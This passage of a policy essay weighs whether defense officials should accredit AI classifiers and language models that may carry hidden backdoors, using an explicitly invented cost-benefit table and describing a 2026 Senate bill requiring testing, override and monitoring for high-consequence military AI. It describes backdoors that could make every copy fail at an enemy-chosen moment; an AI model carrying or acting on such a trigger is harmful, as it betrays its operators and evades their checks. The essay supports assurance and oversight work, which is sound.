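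The opposing view is that some uses should wait until someone can assure the content of a model. Its supporters can point out that a backdoor can make every copy fail at once, at a moment the enemy picks, so a good peacetime record is weak evidence of how the model will perform on the first day of a war. They can also cite the Pentagon's ban on accepting unmanageable risks, since it is hard to call a risk managed if nobody can estimate it or detect when it occurs.

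The main objection is that nobody knows when such assurance will be possible, so waiting could mean a permanent ban. An agency that turns down a good classifier also has to accept that tired analysts will miss some tanks. An official who demanded proof of content for models but not for the operating system they run on would be inconsistent.

Both sides have a point, but whether something independent of the model can catch a wrong answer in time probably matters more than the model itself. If an analyst with a thermal image has two minutes to overrule the label, a sound process and good tests should be enough to accredit the model. If the system acts within a second and nothing else examines the vehicle, no record of custody makes up for the missing check, and the official should refuse accreditation.

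### How the stakes change the answer

A rough calculation shows how much the use matters. Let B be what the agency gains from the model, D the damage if an enemy exploits a backdoor, and p the probability that this happens despite all safeguards. If these were the only considerations, using the model would be worthwhile as long as p·D is smaller than B, which means that p must be below B/D. The figures in this table are invented:

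| Use of the classifier | Gain, B | Damage, D | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting archived photographs | $200,000 | $1 million | 20% |
| Choosing which live pictures analysts see first | $2 million | $100 million | 2% |
| Deciding alone which vehicles may pass a checkpoint at a command post | $2 million | $20 billion | 0.01% |

Nobody can calculate p, but an official can judge whether the evidence could plausibly support the figure in the last column. For archived photographs, ordinary supplier checks and tests are probably enough. For live pictures, the agency needs most of the assurance case. The 0.01% figure at the checkpoint would need much stronger evidence than a clean scan, especially if the enemy has prepared for the scanner.

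Safeguards also change the figures. Narrow permissions mainly reduce D, and independent checks reduce p. A guard who looks into each vehicle at the checkpoint could bring the figures for the third use close to those for the second. The figures rise when a unit starts relying on a classifier for a purpose nobody assessed, so the authorisation should end when the use changes.

In June 2026 Gillibrand introduced another bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, that would build this distinction into law. It would class nuclear weapons, support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, and several other uses as high-consequence. An official no lower than an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each such application in writing. Before that, the department would have to test it under realistic conditions, including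 adversarial ones where feasible, document its known limitations, and provide override, fallback and monitoring procedures. The bill's definition of a contractor incident includes poisoned training data and the discovery of a backdoor.

The bill had not moved beyond the Senate Armed Services Committee when its text was published. It does not require proof that a model has no backdoor, even for nuclear weapons. The senior official would therefore lack the same evidence as any other official, but would have more authority to refuse approval.

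If an official refuses a model as small as the vehicle classifier, the agency can train a replacement and still do the task. An official who refuses a contractor's frontier language model usually has no such alternative.
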